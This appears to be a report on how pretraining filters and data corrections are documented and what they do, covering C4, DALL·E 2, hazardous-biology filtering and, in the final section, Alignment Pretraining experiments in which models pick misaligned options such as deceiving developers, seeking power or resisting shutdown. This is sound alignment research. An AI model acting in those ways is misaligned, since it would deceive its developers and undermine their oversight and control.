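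In the finished C4, 97.8% of documents are in White-aligned English and only 0.07% are in African American English. Given the removal rate, African American English made up about 0.11% of documents before the blocklist was applied. The blocklist made the shortage considerably worse, but most of it already existed. The exact figures depend on how well a model built from tweets classifies web pages.

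Dodge and colleagues expect models trained on such data to do poorly on text from and about minorities. This is plausible, but they did not train models with and without the blocklist, so they measured its side effects on the corpus and only predicted those on behavior. They did find one change in T5 itself. Its vocabulary came from the cleaned English text, where words on the blocklist never occur, so T5 has no single token for "sex" and splits the word into "s" and "ex".

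*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* recommends against using blocklists to filter web text, and argues that documentation should describe the data a filter excluded as well as the data it kept. A developer can describe the excluded data without training a model, as long as someone keeps the removed pages.

### Seven filters on the same web text

The C4 example covers one corpus and one word list, whereas Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, compared several kinds of filter. They first read 55 technical reports on English language models and identified eight strategies for keeping harmful content out of pretraining data, including word lists, toxicity classifiers, lists of banned websites and classifiers that select text resembling a trusted source. They found no strategy mentioned for ten models or model families, including Claude, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3. They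 also found that descriptions have become vaguer. Some earlier developers released their filtering scripts, whereas the report on Google's Gemma models mentions only "heuristics and model-based classifiers" that remove harmful or low-quality content.

Stranisci and Hardmeier then ran seven filters on the same text, five samples of about 103,000 English pages each from the August 2024 Common Crawl snapshot. They used software to find people's names and looked them up in a database of 10.8 million people with known gender and origin, which they had built mainly from Wikidata, a public collection of facts. This gave about 128,000 mentions per sample. They sorted the people into Western and "post-colonial" men and women. The post-colonial groups include minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

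The first five filters in the table target harmful text. The two quality filters keep documents that resemble either Wikipedia or OpenWebText, a collection of pages linked from upvoted Reddit posts. The middle columns give the percentage of mentions that each filter removed, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women | Women's share of remaining mentions |
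|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 21.5% |
| C4's word list | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 21.2% |
| HateBase word list | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 21.4% |
| Perspective classifier | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 21.5% |
| FastText classifier | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 21.4% |
| profanity-check classifier | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.52 | 21.4% |
| Quality (Wikipedia) | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 | 22.1% |
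| Quality (OpenWebText) | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 | 24.7% |

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filtering out harmful text also makes vulnerable groups, especially women, scarcer in the data. All five harm filters removed mentions of women at a higher overall rate than mentions of men, but the differences were small. Even C4's word list lowered women's share by only 0.3 percentage points, and for Perspective the difference between Western women and Western men was four or five mentions per sample.

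The quality filters changed the balance much more, and in the opposite direction. A developer who applied both C4's word list and the OpenWebText filter would probably end up with a larger share of women than before filtering. This is a good reason to measure the effect of all filters combined as well as each one separately.

The quality filters did not make the text less harmful either. The OpenWebText filter kept 55% of all sentences but 69.3% of those the harm filters had flagged, so flagged sentences became about 26% more common in the remaining text. The Wikipedia filter made them about 6% more common.

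Different harm filters also remove different kinds of harm. The profanity-check classifier flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that FastText flagged. C4's list mostly caught sexual words, while HateBase mostly caught terms connected with race, and one of HateBase's most frequent matches was the phrase "married to". Among the Western women in flagged sentences, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which was not among the top five before filtering. Stranisci and Hardmeier acknowledge that removing such sentences is not necessarily bad. Because a lower count of women can reflect a filter working as intended, a record has to describe which mentions the filter removed as well as how many.

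Like the C4 audit, this benchmark measured data, not models, and it included only people prominent enough to have a database entry. OpenAI's account of DALL·E 2 also covers the effect on models, because OpenAI trained models on both filtered and unfiltered data.

### How OpenAI filtered the DALL·E 2 images

OpenAI trained DALL·E 2, which generates images from written descriptions, on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet. In 2022 OpenAI described three corrections to this dataset: it filtered out violent and sexual images, reweighted the rest, and removed near-duplicates.

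To build the filters, OpenAI wrote a specification for each category of image it wanted to remove and collected a few hundred positive and negative examples. It then trained a classifier and improved it in rounds, asking people to label the images most likely to reveal its mistakes. Some were images the classifier had flagged, many of which were harmless. To find harmful images it had missed, OpenAI trained hundreds of versions on different parts of the labeled data, noted which harmful images they often missed, and searched the unlabeled images for similar ones.

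A classifier of this kind gives each image a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which to remove it. OpenAI chose thresholds that favored *recall*, the share of truly violent or sexual images that the filter catches, and accepted that it would remove many harmless images too. It did so because making a model forget something is much harder than teaching it something new later. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and OpenAI says most of the removed images did not violate its content policy. Developers who filter out hazardous knowledge must also choose between catching more of it and keeping more harmless data.

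OpenAI then trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, with the same settings, one on the unfiltered images and the other on the filtered ones. As intended, the filtered model generally produced less explicit content when people asked for it. But the filtering also had a side effect OpenAI had not expected. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model produced more men than women, while the filtered model produced men almost exclusively.

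OpenAI suggests two reasons why its filters removed images of women more often than images of men. Women may appear in sexual images more often than men do in the original data, so even an accurate filter would remove more images of women. The classifiers may also have been biased, for example because of how OpenAI defined the categories. A better classifier would fix only this bias.

To check how filtering changed the data, OpenAI counted a handful of words in the captions before and after. The frequency of "woman" fell by 14% and that of "man" by 6%. These counts cover the whole dataset, so unlike a comparison of two models, they are not affected by chance variation between training runs.

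The counts confirm the direction of the side effect but do not explain its size. A 14% drop for women and a 6% drop for men reduce the ratio of women to men by about 8.5%. If women made up 30% of the pictures of chief executives in the original data, the same drops would leave them with about 28%, which is far from none. The filters may have removed a much larger share of the women in pictures resembling executives than of women in general, or the model may have exaggerated a modest imbalance. OpenAI gives no counts of generated images, so readers cannot work out the size of the change in behavior. The lesson for documentation is that a small shift in the data can come with a large shift in a model's output.

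### How the reweighting works

OpenAI aimed to restore the balance of the unfiltered data, including any bias already in it, rather than give men and women equal shares.

OpenAI explains the idea with a toy dataset that is half cats and half dogs. A filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs, so two thirds of the remaining photos show cats. Doubling the training loss on each dog photo restores the balance, much as if each one appeared twice.

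In a real dataset nobody has labeled every image by type, so OpenAI estimated the weights with another classifier. It drew equally many random images from the unfiltered and filtered datasets and trained the classifier to predict which dataset an image came from. The weight of an image is

w = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

If the classifier gives an image a probability of 0.8 of coming from the unfiltered data, the weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4. Images of that kind are four times as common in the unfiltered sample as in the filtered one, so each remaining image counts four times.

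The formula is closely related to the nonresponse weights that pollsters use. Pollsters weight respondents by the inverse of their group's response rate, and OpenAI in effect weighted images by the inverse of the rate at which similar images survived the filter. If the filter keeps a fraction R of all images and a fraction r of some type, that type's share of the data changes by a factor of r/R, and a weight of R/r undoes the change. In the toy example, R is 0.375, so cats get a weight of 0.375/0.5 = 0.75 and dogs get 0.375/0.25 = 1.5, again a ratio of 1 to 2. With 95% of all images kept, a weight of 4 implies that only about 24% of similar images survived.

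The classifier has to be fairly weak for this to work. A very powerful one could learn the filter's exact rule and identify every image in the filtered dataset as a kind that the filter always keeps. Then r would be 1 for all of them, every image would get the same weight of 0.95, and nothing would change. OpenAI needed a classifier that could detect broad categories containing both kept and removed images, such as pictures of women, but couldn't predict which individual images the filter would remove. It used a *linear probe*, a very simple classifier that takes its inputs from another model, in this case a small version of CLIP, which relates images to text.

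A pollster who weights survey responses hopes that the young people who responded resemble those who did not. OpenAI weighted its images knowing that the remaining images of women differed from many of the removed ones. It wanted them to differ because it was trying to restore the number of women without restoring the sexual content.

OpenAI based its method on *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision* (Choi, Grover and colleagues, 2019), which used a classifier to weight a large biased dataset so that it resembled a small representative one. In tests on photographs of celebrities' faces where one attribute, such as gender, was unbalanced, reweighting reduced the bias by about 37% on average compared with simpler methods and produced images of similar quality.

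Choi and colleagues recommend first checking that the classifier is *calibrated*, so that, for example, about 80% of the images to which it gives a probability of 0.8 come from the dataset it names. The weights rise steeply at high probabilities, from 9 at a probability of 0.9 to 19 at 0.95, so a small error in the probability can double a weight. They also warn that unequal weights can make the loss vary more between the images in a batch (the small group used in each training step), though they did not observe this in their experiments.

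### What the weights cost

OpenAI's toy example is simple enough to calculate a cost with Kish's formula. If the dataset starts with 500 cats and 500 dogs, the filter leaves 250 cats and 125 dogs. With dogs weighted by 2, the effective sample size is

n_eff = (250 × 1 + 125 × 2)² / (250 × 1² + 125 × 2²) = 500² / 750 ≈ 333

The 375 remaining photos are worth about 333 equally weighted ones, a design effect of 375/333, or 1.125. Weighting therefore loses the equivalent of about 42 photos, far fewer than the 625 of 1,000 that the filter removed. The calculation does not account for the lost variety among dog photos, which weighting cannot restore. Dogs again make up half of the weighted data, but that half now consists of 125 different photos instead of 500.

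Nobody outside OpenAI can do this calculation for DALL·E 2. OpenAI mentions a weight of 4 as an illustration but doesn't report how many images had weights that large. If 1% of the images counted four times as much as the rest, the design effect would be 1.08. If 10% did, it would be 1.48, equivalent to losing about a third of the images. OpenAI could have resolved this uncertainty by publishing the design effect or a short table of the weights. Choi and colleagues did publish a chart of their weights for each subgroup, which shows that underrepresented groups received larger weights on average.

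### How complete OpenAI's record is

OpenAI's account is much more detailed than the one sentence on C4's blocklist. It gives the purpose of the filters, explains why OpenAI preferred high recall, and describes an unwelcome side effect, supported by a comparison run. It also describes the fix in enough detail for others to try and reports a measurement from before and after the fix.

The evidence that the repair worked is weaker. OpenAI continued training the filtered model with the new weights and found that it behaved much more like the unfiltered model. This was a reasonable first check, but it covered only the examples of bias that OpenAI had already found, so it could not reveal biases that nobody had noticed. For a more thorough test, OpenAI recounted the words in the captions, weighting each caption by its image's weight. The frequency changes shrank for most of the words it checked,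 and for "man" and "woman" they almost disappeared. This shows that the weights rebalanced the data, but it is limited evidence about the model because data and behavior can change by very different amounts, as the "a ceo" example suggests.

The sentence with the main result also contains a mistake. It lists the new reductions for "man" and "woman" as 1% and −1%, and the old ones as 14% and 6%, respectively, but OpenAI earlier gives 14% for "woman" and 6% for "man". OpenAI most likely reversed the order of the words, so "woman" ended 1% below its original frequency and "man" 1% above. The mistake does not affect the conclusion, but a small table would have made it easier to catch.

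The same account documents another correction better. OpenAI had noticed that its earlier models sometimes reproduced training images, so it tested for this with 50,000 prompts from the training data. It found a few hundred true copies, nearly all of them simple graphics with many near-duplicates in the dataset. OpenAI removed the near-duplicates, which made up almost a quarter of the images, but worried that this might make the model worse. For example, similar pictures of a clock showing different times might have taught the model to tell the times apart. To check, OpenAI trained two models with identical settings, one on the full data and one on the reduced data, and human evaluators slightly preferred the images from the model trained on the reduced data. When OpenAI repeated the 50,000-prompt test, it found no copies.

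This record covers the size of the correction, its success and a possible side effect, all based on trained models. However, a general preference test would probably not detect a loss of skill at drawing clocks. The two corrections may also work against each other, because a weight of 4 has much the same effect as repeating an image four times, and the earlier models tended to copy repeated images. OpenAI describes the corrections separately and does not say whether the model that produced no copies had also been trained with the weights. A developer who makes several corrections to the same data should record whether the tests covered all of them together.

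Outside researchers could test only the finished product. Naik and Nushi (2023), in *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, requested images from DALL·E 2 and had annotators label the perceived gender, race and age of the people shown. Of 50 images of a "person", 70% showed men. Almost none of the images of a CEO showed a woman. The share of women was within 5 percentage points of US labor statistics for only eight of 43 occupations.

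The reweighting may have worked as intended despite these results, because OpenAI had set out to undo only the bias that the filter added. The results do show how much bias can remain when a correction aims only to match the unfiltered data. Without the unfiltered model, Naik and Nushi could not tell how much of the remaining bias came from the original images rather than the filter. OpenAI also worked on the problem outside the training data. *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* announced a technique that applies when a prompt mentions a person without specifying race or gender. In OpenAI's internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the technique was applied. A test of the product after such a change measures the combined effect of the data correction and the new technique.

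*Who's in and who's out?* (2024) audited a common method of filtering CommonPool, an open collection of captioned images from the web. The method uses CLIP to score how well each image matches its caption and discards poor matches. It is meant to improve quality, not safety, but the audit found that it removed data associated with LGBTQ+ people, older women and younger men at higher rates. Some of these groups were already underrepresented before filtering. Because the dataset is public, researchers could examine what the filter removed, as they could with C4.

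### DALL·E 3

For its next image generator, OpenAI relaxed the broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for particular categories, such as graphic sexualization and hateful imagery (*DALL·E 3 System Card*, 2023). OpenAI says it did this to enlarge the training set and reduce bias against generating women, who were overrepresented among the images that the sexual content filter removed. More precise filtering addresses the cause of this bias because it keeps harmless images that the old filter would have discarded, while weights can only make the remaining images of women count more.

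The record of this change is much less detailed than the one for DALL·E 2. OpenAI does not report how many images it regained or how the images of women changed, and it does not compare models trained with the old and new filters. OpenAI writes that it "lowered the threshold", which for many classifiers would mean removing more images, and only its mention of a larger dataset makes clear that it removed fewer. The more recent *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports in detail how often OpenAI's safety checks on prompts and finished images catch violations, for example 96.1% of violating images in the standard mode, but contains nothing about filters on the training data or their effect on different groups.

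In early tests, the people in DALL·E 3's images were mostly White, young and female. OpenAI describes this as similar to DALL·E 2, although Naik and Nushi had found that DALL·E 2 showed mostly men. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) later found more women than men in DALL·E 3's images for 28 of 30 professions. The new filter may have contributed to this reversal, but other things changed too. DALL·E 3 also used licensed images, and ChatGPT rewrote users' prompts, partly to describe a more diverse range of people. Without a comparison run that changed only the filter, we can't tell how much of the shift it caused.

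## Filtering hazardous biology out of training text

Some published biology could help someone cause serious harm, and a language model trained on it may learn to explain it. Developers can train a finished model to refuse questions about it, but the knowledge stays in the model. This matters most for *open-weight* models, whose parameters anyone can download and train further. Some developers therefore filter hazardous text out of the pretraining data so that the model never learns it.

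O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with and without filters for hazardous biology text, and described the filtering in detail in *Deep Ignorance*. They withheld some material for security reasons, so the paper is a good test case for how much a developer can safely disclose.

### A two-stage filter

The team came from EleutherAI, the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. They defined hazardous content using WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test written by experts. Its questions cover knowledge related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. The test's creators also supply 24,453 scientific papers on the same topics to researchers who register.

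The first stage of the filter is a blocklist. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 of the papers and then check that each term was relevant to biological risk. They dropped terms that were also common in general biology papers, which left 6,178. Documents containing two or more of these terms went on to further review, although one passage of the paper gives the threshold as more than two. Searching for the terms takes little compute, and more than 90% of documents fell below the threshold.

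The second stage is a classifier, a small language model fine-tuned on 198,184 labeled documents. It assigns a score from 0 to 1 to each document that the blocklist flagged, and the team removed those that scored above 0.0105. This low threshold catches almost all suspicious documents, along with many harmless ones.

The models had 6.9 billion parameters. They trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of selected data in a midtraining stage, which the paper calls annealing. The *strong filter* used only the blocklist in both stages and removed 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of midtraining documents. The *weak filter* was the same in pretraining but added the classifier in midtraining, where it removed 4.96% of documents. As with C4's blocklist, the share of text removed could be much larger than the share of documents.

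Every model trained on 550 billion tokens, so the filtered models trained on some of their remaining text more than once. Under the weak filter, the team also replaced the removed midtraining documents with others that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared. This kept the share of scientific text roughly constant, so that a comparison with the unfiltered model would not confuse the effect of losing hazardous biology with the effect of losing science in general. Even the most compute-intensive version of the filter added less than 1% to the compute used for training.

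### Effects on hazardous and general knowledge

The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Random guessing would score 25% on both hazard tests.

| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, options shown | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| Hazardous biology, options hidden | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU (57 academic and professional topics) | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
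| PIQA (everyday physics) | 76.4 | 75.7 | 76.9 |
| LAMBADA (predicting a passage's last word) | 47.1 | 47.3 | 54.1 |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 55.8 | 55.9 | 55.8 |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the options were hidden. They did better when the options were shown, probably because a model can sometimes rule out wrong answers without knowing the subject. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the full WMDP-Bio test. Three other models all answered the same 405 of its 1,273 questions correctly from the options alone, so O'Brien and colleagues excluded those questions from the first row. The strong filter lowered the score on the full test from 52.8% to 39.9%, but judging by that test alone would greatly overstate how much of the knowledge the model had kept. A record of whether a filter worked therefore needs to name the test and give the score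 for guessing.

The filter might also have lowered the scores by removing practice questions in multiple-choice format. To check, the team trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on another 98,764 multiple-choice documents. Both gained about 2 points, so the gap between them remained.

The paper reports no loss of unrelated abilities, and the table broadly supports this. The largest drop is 1.7 points, on MMLU under the strong filter. But the paper reports only one trained model for each combination of filters, so differences of a point or two could be chance. The 7-point gain on LAMBADA is also doubtful, because another table lists the unfiltered model at 51.9%, which would reduce the gain to about 2 points.

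An average over 57 topics can also hide a loss in the few closest to the filtered material. If all topics counted equally, a 10-point drop in four of them would lower the average by only 0.7 points. The team therefore scored the four topics on biology, virology and genetics separately from the other 53. It also tested high-school and college biology on their own, because a model should keep that knowledge.

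### What the filter removed by mistake

On a labeled test set, the blocklist caught 98% of the hazardous documents (recall), but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous (precision). Neither figure describes the real training data, because more than a third of the test documents were hazardous, a far higher share than in ordinary web text. The harmless web pages in the test set were also ones the blocklist had already flagged. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure error rates on the training data because labeling enough of it would have been too difficult.

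For another released model, they raised the classifier's threshold to 0.5, and the two stages together removed only 0.94% of pretraining documents. If that threshold separated hazardous from harmless text correctly, almost 90% of the documents that the blocklist alone removed were harmless. This estimate is rough because the classifier makes mistakes too, and the true share could be quite different.

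The paper also includes a random sample of the documents that the weak filter removed, sorted by source. Among them are a news article on oil prices during the COVID-19 pandemic, a Wikipedia page about a basketball tournament canceled in 2020, and a question from a programming forum about making software harder to reverse-engineer. O'Brien and colleagues judge that most removals from that group of forums were errors, and that non-technical writing about the pandemic was often removed by mistake from other sources. None of the general tests in the table would show whether the filtering made a model worse at answering questions about the economy of 2020. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the filters may affect behavior "in unpredictable ways beyond the scope of standard benchmarks".

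These examples took little effort to collect and are probably more useful to a reader than the precision figure, because they suggest where to look for side effects.

### What the filter did not prevent

Filtering is harder to undo than post-training safeguards, which is its main advantage. The filtered models resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens of related text, more than ten times as much as the best post-training methods in the comparison withstood. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles, which a customer might do innocently, quickly weakened those methods but left the filtered models' scores unchanged.

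However, the filtered models could still use hazardous information that someone gave them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. Filtering limits what a model learns in training, so it offers little protection when the model can search the web. Circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of chosen subjects, helped defend against supplied information, but no combination of defenses withstood further training and supplied documents together.

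Filtering also seems to work poorly against general tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues tested a model that other researchers had trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content. It was only slightly harder to retrain than an unfiltered model, and examples in the prompt led it to comply with harmful requests more easily. They suggest that filters can remove precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the data, but not tendencies such as rudeness or compliance, which need no special knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise concludes that filtering seems more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviors.

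*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) found that filtering was selective but not durable against further training.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to make filtering more durable by also suppressing the unwanted knowledge during pretraining. Besides training the model on the filtered text, they repeatedly adjusted it to increase its loss on the unwanted text, in effect giving that text a negative weight. In their test on medical knowledge, a model with 1 billion parameters trained this way needed over 20 times as much further training on medical text to match an unfiltered model as it did after filtering alone. A record that described this correction only as a filter would omit the suppression step that made it more durable.

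### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A document filter discards a whole article because of a few passages and keeps hazardous sentences in articles mostly about something else. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) reduced both errors by filtering individual tokens. Because their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to have dangerous abilities, they used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge and biology as the neighboring subject to preserve.

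The document classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. About 77% of all documents contained at least one medical token, so a document filter that caught every medical passage would have to discard most of the corpus.

Rathi and Radford tested two kinds of token filter. With *loss masking*, the model still reads medical tokens as context but does not learn to predict them, because they have zero weight in the training loss. *Removal* also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never sees the original. In models with 521 million parameters, token filtering harmed predictions of biology text less than document filtering that suppressed medical knowledge equally well.

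The effect grew with model size. For the largest model, token removal caused a 7,000-fold *compute slowdown* in medicine, meaning that an unfiltered model could reach the same loss on medical text with 1/7,000 of the training compute. Document filtering caused a slowdown of about 30-fold. The 7,000-fold figure is probably imprecise because it seems to rely on extending the curve beyond the data. Compute for models trained this way grows roughly with the square of their size, so 1/7,000 of it would suit a model of about 22 million parameters, but the smallest model in the main series had 61 million.

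The filtered models also scored close to chance on two medical exams. Token filtering slightly reduced scores in biology and had no noticeable effect on other subjects. The filtered models gave fluent but false answers to health questions. One attributed botulism, a bacterial poisoning, to bullying and peer pressure. Developers who remove a subject from the data should therefore record what the model does when users ask about it.

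One remedy is to train the model to refuse such questions. Some researchers had worried that filtered models would be harder to train this way, since they might not recognize the subject. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones, using three random seeds. On new health questions, the model trained with token removal refused twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary questions. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

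In this experiment, alignment means only that the model learned when to refuse. Rathi and Radford think the model learned to tell familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones, which is enough to refuse a whole subject. Models trained with token filtering were noticeably worse than models trained on unfiltered text at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, so a developer probably could not teach them to answer questions about one and refuse the other.

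Token filtering also depends heavily on accurate labels. The best classifier disagreed with the reference labels for 11% of tokens, and adding even a few more errors made filtering much less effective. A lower threshold can compensate, but it makes the model worse at everything else. Filtering that began 40% of the way through training was about ten times less effective than filtering from the start, so a record should include when a filter was in use and how accurate it was.

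*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a way to train a model so that unwanted knowledge collects in a small part of its parameters, which the developer then erases. This avoids the choice between a narrow filter, which for Wikipedia might remove only biology articles, and a broad one, which would also remove articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. In the paper's experiments, the method preserved more knowledge of neighboring subjects than either filter for the same reduction in biology knowledge.

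### What system cards say about such filters

In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mentioned filtering harmful content out of pretraining data. None gave precise details of what they removed, how much, by what method, or how they judged the result.

The company documents from 2026 contain little more. The section on training data in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has one sentence about filtering, and it mentions reducing personal information but not biology. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI attributes improvements in the model's alignment partly to the composition of its pretraining data, but doesn't explain what changed. For the earlier GPT-5.6, OpenAI described "rigorous filtering" and safety classifiers that reduce harmful or sensitive content, but gave no amounts or error rates. Anthropic's Transparency Hub, a website with summaries of its models,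 describes the filtering for Claude Sonnet 5.5 as including "deduplication and classification". Classification could refer to hazardous text, but it could equally refer to the quality filters that most developers use.

Such brief descriptions make test results hard to interpret. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi attributes that model's limited abilities in hacking and biological threats partly to Anthropic's avoidance of relevant training. Anthropic may have filtered the pretraining data, or it may only have left out certain exercises later in training. The difference matters for security because someone who stole the model could probably restore an ability more easily if the model had been pretrained on the underlying material.

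### What developers can publish safely

The C4 audit recommends describing the excluded data, but there is a serious objection to doing this for hazardous biology. Most of the removed documents are already public, but finding and selecting them takes expertise. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and they believe that getting good data may be the main obstacle to restoring the missing knowledge. A developer who published the removed documents would therefore weaken the filter and point people to dangerous material.

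A full blocklist carries less risk because it contains terms rather than instructions, but it could still guide a search. How much it would help is uncertain, because many of the terms are routine, such as "bioinformatics", and all of them come from published papers. O'Brien and colleagues released their code and models and printed a random sample of 100 terms, but they withheld the removed documents and redacted the parts of their prompts that defined what was hazardous.

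Their choices suggest how developers could divide the facts about such a filter.

| Fact | Public record | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The field and the reason for filtering it | Detailed definitions of hazardous content |
| Amount | Share of documents and tokens removed, by source and training stage | The removed documents |
| Method | Type of filter, number of terms, thresholds | The full blocklist and the trained classifier |
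| Errors | Overall precision and recall, with examples of harmless removals | Missed material, by hazardous topic |
| Replacement | Sources and amounts of added or repeated text | Usually nothing |
| Effects | Overall hazard scores, and scores on harmless neighboring subjects, with and without the filter | Hazardous questions that the model still answers correctly |

Developers also need to avoid revealing hazardous information indirectly. If they publish both the unfiltered and filtered versions of a corpus, anyone can compare the two to find the removed documents. Error rates for narrow hazardous topics would show which dangerous subjects a model can still answer questions about, but an overall rate would not.

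A developer could let vetted auditors inspect a blocklist that it does not publish, much as researchers can already apply for access to the WMDP papers. The auditors could check for side effects that the published figures do not cover, such as the loss of ordinary writing about the pandemic.

The security objection is a good reason to withhold the items in the last column, but it does not apply to those in the middle column. A company that omits the share of text it removed or the effect on college biology needs a different justification, such as trade secrecy.

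## Changing what a model reads about AI

Web text contains a lot of writing about AI, including science fiction in which machines turn on people and research papers on how models might deceive their developers. A model trained on this text may learn that text about an AI often continues with the AI doing things its developers do not want, such as deceiving them, seeking power or resisting shutdown. If a developer then tells the model that it is an AI assistant, it may behave the same way. This hypothesis is called *self-fulfilling misalignment*.

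Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the hypothesis in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models on data that differed only in text about AI. They removed such text from some models' data, added new text to others', and did both for a few models, so their results also show how the two corrections combine.

### Four versions of the training data

All the models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining.

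| Model | Existing text about AI | Added documents |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Kept | None |
| Filtered | Mostly removed | None |
| Bad examples | Kept | AIs behaving badly, 5.5 billion tokens |
| Good examples | Kept | AIs behaving well, 5.5 billion tokens |

The filter was a blocklist. Tice and colleagues wanted it to catch nearly all negative portrayals of AI and accepted that it would also remove many harmless documents. Some terms, such as "Skynet", "OpenAI" or "transformer", were enough to remove a document on their own. The term "transformer" probably also removed pages on electrical equipment. Other terms counted only in combination, such as "robot" with "dangerous". The list flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the midtraining data.

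They filled the gap with random repeats of the remaining documents. The biology filter's designers had replaced the scientific text they removed in midtraining with other scientific text, but this filter had no such safeguard, and much of what it removed was about science and software. The filtered model was therefore trained on less technical writing in general, as well as less writing about AI.

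Language models wrote the added documents as news articles, research papers, textbook chapters and stories. In each, an AI faces a high-stakes choice and takes either the good or the bad option, and the document explains why the AI rejected the other. These documents made up about 1% of the training tokens.

### Misalignment before and after post-training

The main test has 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or to the AI's own values. The language model Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from texts on AI safety. For the 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts, Tice and colleagues generated matching documents, with an average of about 2,800 good and 2,800 bad documents per question. They generated none for the other 1,503 questions, which came from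 a textbook.

The models then went through the same post-training, first on 2.15 million example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse responses. The table shows the percentage of misaligned choices, averaged over eight versions of the prompt. The last column shows the results with an added instruction to be "helpful, honest, and harmless".

| Model | Articles, before post-training | Textbook, before post-training | Articles, after | Articles, after, with instruction |
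|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7 | 39.6 | 34.9 | 33.5 |
| Filtered | 30.9 | 21.7 | 30.8 | 27.7 |
| Bad examples | 50.8 | 40.1 | 26.9 | 20.9 |
| Good examples | 9.2 | 5.9 | 13.2 | 9.3 |

Good examples made by far the largest difference, and much of that difference remained after post-training. The evidence that bad examples cause harm is weaker. Random guessing scores 50%, so the rise from 44.7% to 50.8% only brought the model to chance. The unfiltered model also had the strongest tendency to choose an option by its position. Each question appeared with its options in both orders, so a model that always chose the first option would score 50%.

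After post-training, the model that had read bad examples made fewer misaligned choices than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad conduct may make that conduct easier to suppress in post-training. A developer who tested only before post-training would have wrongly recorded that the bad examples increased misaligned choices in the finished assistant.

### When the documents enter training

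Tice and colleagues spread the 5.5 billion tokens of added documents over all of training. They also tried adding 0.5 billion tokens late, either during midtraining or in a short extra stage of *continued pretraining* afterwards. The extra stage used 1 billion tokens, half from added documents and half from repeated midtraining text. The table shows the percentage of misaligned choices on the article questions, which for the unfiltered model was 44.7% before post-training and 34.9% after.

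| Documents added | Good examples, before | Good examples, after | Bad examples, before | Bad examples, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 9.2 | 13.2 | 50.8 | 26.9 |
| Midtraining only | 6.0 | 24.2 | 67.2 | 44.6 |
| Continued pretraining only | 0.9 | 15.2 | 73.5 | 45.7 |

Before post-training, documents added late in training had a larger effect with an eleventh of the text. The scores of 67.2% and 73.5% are well above chance and much better evidence for self-fulfilling misalignment than the 50.8% in the main experiment. Bad examples added late also made the finished model worse than the unfiltered one, whereas bad examples spread throughout training made it better. If a record gave only the type and share of the added text, and not when it was added, readers could not tell which result to expect.

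According to the paper, adding good examples in midtraining alone captures most of the benefit. This is true before post-training, but afterward midtraining alone gave only about half the reduction achieved by adding documents throughout training, or about 80% when the model was instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless. Continued pretraining did better, but the paper doesn't report a model given the same extra stage with only ordinary text, so some of the change could come from the additional training.

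### Filtering and adding documents together

Four of the models cover every combination of filtering and good examples. These are their rates on the article questions before post-training.

| | No added documents | Good examples throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7 | 9.2 |
| Filtered | 30.9 | 4.2 |

Filtering alone lowered the rate by 13.8 points, and good examples alone lowered it by 35.5. Using both lowered it to 4.2%, only 5 points below the rate with good examples alone. The two effects could not have added up in full, because a drop of 49.3 points would have put the rate at −4.6%.

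In relative terms, however, filtering cut misaligned choices by 31% without the good examples and by 54% with them. Reporting only that filtering "added little" would hide this, so it is better to publish all four rates.

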